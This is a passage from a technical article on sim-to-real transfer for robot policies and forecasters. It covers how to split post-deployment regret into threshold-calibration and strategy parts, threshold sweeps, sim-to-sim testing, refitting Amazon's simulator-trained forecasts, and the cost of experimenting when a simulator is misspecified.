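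The guarantee holds only if the simulated and real situations come from the same distribution. The extra objects in this experiment came from public collections of 3D models, because no large set of real objects with matching models exists. If those models are harder to grasp than the real objects, the estimate will be too low. The simulator must also be fixed before the paired trials. If an engineer tunes it to match those 60 results, the rectifier will be too small and vary too little, and the interval may miss the true value more often than it should.

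A related technique, control variates, scales the simulated scores by how well they correlate with the real ones. Badithela and colleagues warn that it has no guarantee for small samples. In their sim-to-sim test, its intervals appeared to contain the true value less often as the number of simulated trials grew. Before running thousands of simulations, an engineer can use a few dozen pairs of real and simulated scores, Y and f, to check whether the variance of Y − f is clearly smaller than the variance of Y. If it isn't, the money is better spent on more real trials.

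## Telling a wrong threshold from a failed strategy

A policy that does badly after deployment may need only a new threshold, or it may need a new strategy. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy's success rate does not show where or why transfer failed. Engineers can learn more by changing only the threshold and measuring how much of the lost score comes back.

### Splitting the regret

The comparison needs three average returns, all from the target environment. J_trained is the return of the policy as trained, J_refit is the return of the same policy after engineers refit only its threshold or scale on target data, and J_best is the return of a policy optimized for the target. The regret, J_best − J_trained, then splits into

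structural part = J_best − J_refit

calibration part = J_refit − J_trained

The two parts always add up to the regret because J_refit cancels, and they would do so with any policy in place of the refit one. The split is informative because the refit can change the policy's settings but not how it orders situations.

In the stopping example, moving the cutoff from 0.54 to 1.79 removes all the regret, so all of it is due to calibration. Now suppose the real signal is also weaker, with a mean of 1 before a failure instead of 2, and that a policy trained on real data could combine the machine's other sensors into a signal as good as the simulated one.

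| Cost per case in reality | Same signal | Weaker signal |
|---|---|---|
| As trained, cutoff 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Only the cutoff refitted | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Optimized for reality | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Calibration part of the regret** | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| **Structural part of the regret** | 0 | 0.07 |

With the weaker signal, refitting still removes most of the regret, but the refitted policy's loss is 0.19 per case, barely below the 0.20 for never stopping. A new threshold may therefore not make the policy useful, even when most of the regret comes from calibration.

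Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived a split of this kind for one-off yes-or-no decisions. They start from a model's stated probability p and replace it with c(p), the share of cases with that score in which the event really happens. They proved that applying the cost threshold p* to c(p) is the best possible rule among those that use only the model's output. If c(p) never falls as p rises, moving the threshold works equally well. Wherever the original and corrected decisions differ, the calibration regret is

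(c_false + c_miss) × | c(p) − p* |

At a reading of 0.54, the real probability of failure is 0.8 percent, below the 9.1 percent threshold. Stopping therefore has a higher expected loss than continuing, by 11 × (0.091 − 0.008), or 0.91.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the remainder the grouping regret, because it arises when a model gives the same score to cases with different risks. Suppose the warehouse robot estimates that every bag has an 8 percent chance of tearing, which is also its threshold for calling. Half the bags are paper and tear 1 percent of the time, and the other half are plastic and tear 15 percent of the time. Pulling the paper bags and calling for the plastic ones would earn 0.175 more per bag than treating them alike, but no threshold can separate them. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits prediction error in a similar way, defining calibration error as the part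 that the best possible post-processing would remove.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their estimates with six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Estimated calibration regret predicted the benefit of recalibration well (r² = 0.88), while standard measures of calibration error hardly predicted it. A model's probabilities can be far off without changing any decision at the threshold in use. To judge whether a refit will help, engineers should therefore measure the loss from the model's decisions rather than the error in its probabilities.

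### How to run the comparison

Before they see any real-world results, engineers should decide what the refit may change. A single cutoff, or a single factor that multiplies every action, is a safe choice.

The engineers also need separate data for fitting and testing. If they test the refitted policy on the cases used to fit it, it will look too good, and they will blame the threshold for some of the loss that the strategy caused. If they fit it on too few cases, they can make the opposite mistake. In the stopping example, a sample of 100 real cases contains two failures on average and has a 13 percent chance of containing none. When there are none, the best cutoff for that sample is never to stop, and the engineers might blame the strategy for a poor result caused by a lack of data.

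A refitted threshold needs testing in different situations to show how widely it applies. The Shanghai monograph *Physical AI* describes the same kind of testing for a robot that fails on a particular drawer. After the robot is retrained, engineers test it on other drawers at the same site and then at other sites.

Small tests can easily miss the effect of a refit. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), estimates of real grasping success, each based on 20 trials, ranged from 55 to 75 percent, so chance variation could hide a 10-point gain from a refit. Running both versions of the policy on the same objects from the same starting positions removes some of that variation.

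To decide between refitting and retraining, engineers should also give both the same amount of real data, much as Al Rafi and colleagues gave all their traffic-signal methods the same starting policy and budget. If the optimized policy gets a million steps in the target environment and the refit gets 50 trials, the structural part also includes any gain from the extra data. The optimized policy then still shows how much room for improvement there is. The survey *Physical AI* recommends that every sim-to-real study report its budget for real-world adaptation.

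*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) isn't about sim-to-real transfer, but it shows how much a task's own threshold can matter. It describes a rule that aborts a training run when the run's value estimates grow faster than a threshold. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a threshold chosen for that task saved about 247,000 training steps. The threshold chosen for the two-legged Walker2d was about a quarter higher. When used on Ant, it aborted no runs wrongly but caught only 36 percent of the bad ones, and saved only 94,000 steps. Ant's threshold aborted 57 of 64 Walker2d runs, for a net loss of 688,000 steps, even though the warning signal was the same. The 247,000 figure is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the runs used to choose Ant's threshold.

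### Ways the split can mislead

A flexible refit can repair the strategy as well as the settings. Separate cutoffs for paper and plastic bags would recover the warehouse robot's 0.175 per bag, but only by adding the information that plastic is riskier. Similarly, a single scale factor for all of a robot's actions is clearly a setting, but a network that adjusts each action to the situation may supply part of the strategy.

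Even a correction that uses only the policy's own score can fix more than a wrong threshold. The correction that Perez-Lebel and colleagues analyse can map any score to any probability, so it could fix a detector that ranks failures below normal cases. Their split of the loss would attribute all of it to calibration, although the ranking itself is wrong. A stricter test allows only corrections that preserve the order of the scores.

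In longer tasks, a new threshold also changes which states the policy visits, so engineers can't compute J_refit from the old policy's logs and have to run the refitted policy. If the refitted policy does badly in unfamiliar states, the split counts the loss as structural, even though that loss would not have shown up at the old threshold.

If the optimized policy is itself poor, the structural part will look too small, or even negative, as when a retrained traffic controller beat the oracle in Al Rafi and colleagues' benchmark. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes SPOTA, a method that relies on optimized reference policies. It trains a candidate policy, optimizes references for a number of simulated environments, and stops once the candidate's shortfall is small with high confidence. But the optimization can settle on a poor solution,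 which makes the candidate look better than it is. Taking the best of several training runs, including one that starts from the refitted policy, helps, as does treating the measured structural part as a minimum. The reference should have the same sensors and actions as the original policy, or losses caused by missing hardware will be counted as failures of the strategy.

### Sweeping the threshold

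A threshold sweep runs the policy at many thresholds and records how well it performs at each. If the best performance is close to that of the optimized policy but occurs at a different threshold from the one in use, the threshold was wrong. If the policy performs much worse than the optimized policy at every threshold, the problem is in the strategy.

The area under the ROC curve measures the ranking alone. In the stopping example, it falls from 0.92 for the original signal to 0.76 for the weaker one. If a policy doesn't expose its scores, engineers can estimate d-prime, another measure of discrimination, from behaviour alone:

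d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal distribution. The transferred policy stops before 93 percent of failures and in 29 percent of normal cases, so d′ is 1.46 + 0.54 = 2.0. After the refit, the rates are 58 and 3.6 percent, and d′ is 0.21 + 1.79, again 2.0. The policy now stops much less often, but it distinguishes failures from normal cases equally well. With the weaker signal, d′ would be 1.0 at either cutoff. The formula assumes that readings from failures and normal cases are normally distributed with the same spread. If they aren't, changing the threshold alone can change d′.

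In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model, the risk at each step that the current attempt would fail. An alarm goes off when the risk exceeds a threshold that varies over the attempt. In one experiment, they trained the network entirely in simulation and set the threshold using real attempts by a robot arm. This detector detected failures better than one trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real attempts, which suggests that the risk ranking learned in simulation was useful on the real robot. The comparison doesn't show how much refitting the threshold contributed, because neither detector used a threshold set in simulation.

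Their main experiments also show that summary scores from a threshold sweep can be misleading. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested nine levels of tolerance for false alarms and computed the ROC area only over the range those settings covered. On this scale, always predicting failure scores 0, not the usual 0.5, so their value of 0.38 for one real robot policy doesn't mean that the detector was worse than guessing. They also averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over the nine settings. For the same policy, always predicting failure had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for their full method. The full curve is more informative than either number, because an average over thresholds can hide a good setting among bad ones and F1 depends on how common failures are.

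#### Matched coverage

Two policies are easier to compare if they act equally often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real cases are failures, and engineers set both cutoffs so that the machine stops in 47 cases. It catches about 12 failures with the original signal and about 5 with the weaker one. Since the number of stops is the same, the difference comes from how well each signal ranks the cases. Moon compared language models with an external program in this way. Both policies must be tested on the same cases, and matching their stop rates doesn't show how often a policy should stop.

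#### Response to a stated cost

If a policy takes a cost or a confidence target as an input, engineers can vary the input and check that the behaviour moves consistently in the right direction. For example, a robot should call for help more often as the stated penalty for damage rises. It fails the test if it calls less often or if it switches back and forth, as some of the language models did in Moon's tests. The test needs no optimized policy and hardly any real data. It shows whether the policy uses the cost, but a policy that passes could still call for help far too often at every penalty.

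### Tests in other simulators

Testing a policy in a simulator not used in training can expose behavior that works only in the original one. For instance, Suh and colleagues' two trained assistants looked equally good until they talked to a different simulated user. A poor score in a new simulator doesn't identify the cause, because the simulators differ in many ways.

Changing one factor at a time shows which change caused a failure. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026), driving policies move without fine-tuning to a more detailed simulator, where they drive a 2.8-kilometre racetrack first without ice and then with patches of it. Any further drop in performance on the second run comes from the ice. *SPiDR* (2025), which presents a method for keeping robots within safety limits after transfer, tests policies under an unfamiliar change to a parameter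 such as mass or motor strength. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization broke the limits, while those trained with the new method kept to them. Another test in that paper replaces a simple car model with one that includes tyre forces and motor dynamics. This is more realistic, but if a policy fails, engineers can't tell which addition was responsible.

Sim-to-sim tests also make the three-way comparison easier, because engineers can train a reference policy in the altered simulator, refit the original policy's threshold there, and run as many trials as they need. They might find, for example, that a 20-millisecond delay calls for a smaller action scale while a 100-millisecond delay requires retraining. The survey *Physical AI* recommends reporting gaps in observation, dynamics and actuation separately. It also warns that success under the conditions used for fitting doesn't guarantee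 success elsewhere. On a real robot, several differences from the simulator occur together, and a policy that tolerates a delay and a heavy load separately may fail under both at once.

### Refitting forecasts at Amazon

The largest real-world tests of a simple refit concern forecasts, not policies. Amazon's ordering software decides how much of each product to buy, and the combined orders must fit within warehouse capacity. A planner can discourage orders by broadcasting a cost for using that capacity, and needs to predict how many goods will arrive at a given cost. When Amazon introduces a new ordering policy, it has no records of how that policy responds to these costs, so Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Ready from Day 1*, trained forecasting models in a simulator running the new policy.

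After deployment, they corrected the forecasts with a line fitted to early real results:

corrected forecast = α + β × original forecast

The table shows the average percentage error on real arrivals, with normal capacity and with the target for arrivals cut by 20 percent.

| Forecaster | Normal, as trained | Normal, refitted | Reduced, as trained | Reduced, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each product separately, then summed | 16.4 | 20.1 | 13.3 | 16.2 |
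| Totals only | 22.8 | 21.0 | 18.1 | 13.8 |
| Totals plus a summary of the product mix | 15.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 6.9 |

The refit removed more than a third of the best forecaster's error, which means much of that error was in level and scale. With reduced capacity, the product-by-product forecaster beat the totals-only one before the refit but did worse after it, so a team that plans to refit should compare its candidates after refitting.

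Wang and colleagues suggest that the product-by-product forecaster got worse because its errors have a structure that a line can't correct. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because a line can leave the forecasts unchanged (α = 0 and β = 1), so fitting one never increases the squared error on the data used for the fit. If the error rises later, the relationship in the early weeks probably didn't last, or there were too few weeks to estimate it. Keeping the original forecaster as a fallback would have limited the increase in error.

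#### Simulated data or old real data

Wang and colleagues also trained "historical" forecasters on real records from earlier ordering policies, and reported that refitting these had limited benefit. In the first of two past deployments at a major retailer, refitting made the historical totals-only forecaster worse at every horizon, with its error at 4 to 10 weeks rising from 16.0 to 18.0 percent. But the error of the historical product-by-product forecaster at that horizon fell from 19.5 to 14.1 percent, which contradicts the general claim. This was a bigger improvement than its simulator-trained counterpart's (13.4 to 11.2 percent), though the historical forecaster was still less accurate.

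The second deployment would have been a better test, because the historical totals-only forecaster was off by 25 to 28 percent and the simulator-trained one by 9 to 15 percent. A linear correction might have fixed most of the historical forecaster's error if the new policy simply ordered less than the old one, but it could not have done so if the new policy responded differently to the broadcast cost. The results don't include a refitted version of the historical forecaster.

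*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas et al., 2026), a follow-up, describes the refit in more detail. The refit starts after four weeks and is repeated for every new forecast, using only results known by then. The largest gain was in the second deployment, where the error three weeks ahead fell from 9.4 to 6.9 percent. For the totals-only forecaster in the first deployment, the earlier paper reports a refitted error of 18.8 percent at 4 to 10 weeks, while the later one reports 14.8 percent. The original error was 14.8 percent, so the refit either increased the error or left it unchanged.

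#### Fidelity depends on the policy

The follow-up also compares simulated and real quantities for individual products in the first deployment. It fits

real value = β × simulated value

β is about 1 for sales and about 0.9 for inventory, but 0.70 for orders and 0.67 for arriving goods. The simulator may leave out practical constraints that change orders before they are placed, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

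The right scale correction for one product can be wrong for the total across products. Overestimation pulls β below 1, but so do random errors in the simulated values, and these largely cancel in a total. A β of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that the simulator overestimates total arrivals by half. The simulated total was within 13 percent of the real one on average, so multiplying it by 0.67 would probably have made it much worse.

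Wang and colleagues then simulated the new ordering policy for all products, including those that had actually stayed on the old policy. The simulation matched reality better for products that had used the new policy, and they conclude that a simulator's measured fidelity depends on the policy. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because for the other products the test compares a simulated new policy with the real results of an old one. Simulating each group under the policy it actually used would be a cleaner test. Still, a fidelity score from one policy's records is weak evidence about another policy, so engineers should measure fidelity again after any large change, including a refit.

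Neither paper tests whether real capacity decisions improved. The ordering policies stayed the same throughout, and a more accurate forecast can still lead to a worse choice, as with the two shipping options.

### Errors that deployment data cannot reveal

Refitting requires outcomes, and a deployed policy produces them only for the actions it takes. If it stops a machine, nobody learns whether the machine would have failed. The transferred policy stops at every reading above 0.54, so even years of records would not include what happens when a machine keeps running at readings between 0.54 and 1.79, which is the evidence needed to show that the cutoff is too low.

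Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, proved how costly this can be. In their example, a policy chooses between two actions, and the simulator is correct at the start. The policy always takes the better one, whose reward never changes. Each time it does so, the reward of the unused action rises by D. After T₀ periods the two are equal, but the policy never finds out. Over a horizon that ends at period T, its regret is at least

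D × ( (T + 1 − T₀) / 2 )² − D/4

With D = 0.01, T₀ = 10 and T = 109, the regret is about 25, because the best plan would have switched at period 60 and earned an extra 0.5 in each of the remaining 50 periods. Doubling the time after T₀ quadruples the regret. Updating the simulator from the policy's own records doesn't help, however often the operator does it, because the records contain only the unchanged action.

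This result assumes that the simulator estimates the outcomes of each action separately, but data on one action can sometimes help predict the outcomes of another. Suppose a vending machine faces demand for either 5 or 15 drinks a day, and only the share of busy days is unknown. If the operator always stocks 5, the machine sells out every day, so the sales records can't be used to estimate that share. If the operator stocks 10, the machine sells 5 on quiet days and 10 on busy ones. Average sales of 8 then mean that 60 percent of days are busy, so the operator can predict that stocking 15 would sell 11 on average without having tried it.

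Parikh and colleagues show that, in general, when there are K possible conditions with known outcomes, the records identify the share of each condition if and only if the outcomes of the actions tried, together with the fact that the shares add up to 1, provide K independent equations. The correction by Saerens and colleagues, which needs only the readings, would also work in the stopping example. Both approaches assume that some things have stayed the same, and it may not be possible to check those assumptions from the policy's own records.

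Otherwise the operator has to try something the policy advises against. Two worlds that differ only in the results of untried actions produce identical records until someone tries one. Parikh and colleagues proved that any test for such a difference has an expected cost, when nothing has in fact changed, of at least

m × (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

where m is the smallest loss from one trial. Suppose the engineers let the machine continue at a reading of 1.0. If the simulator's failure rate is correct, the chance of failure is 20 percent, so continuing costs 2.0 on average and stopping costs 0.8. Each trial then costs 1.2, and a test with 5 percent false alarms and 20 percent misses costs at least 0.9. The real price would be much higher, since it takes around 20 trials to tell a failure rate of 20 percent from one of 2 percent.

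Whether experiments are worthwhile depends on how much mistakes cost and how widely demand has changed. Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days. When stocking mistakes cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, updating from ordinary sales records usually worked best. Experiments were worthwhile when mistakes were expensive and the change was widespread. When the largest shifts did not show up in the sales records, limited experiments on some of the machines typically earned 72 percent more than the original policy, compared with 51 percent for updating from sales records.

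If nothing had changed and mistakes caused large losses, those experiments usually lost about 2 percent of the original policy's value. Two standard methods that explore on all machines with no cap on losses lost between 16 and 96 percent. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to experiment and for estimating the loss, but it was no better than chance at choosing which experiment to run.
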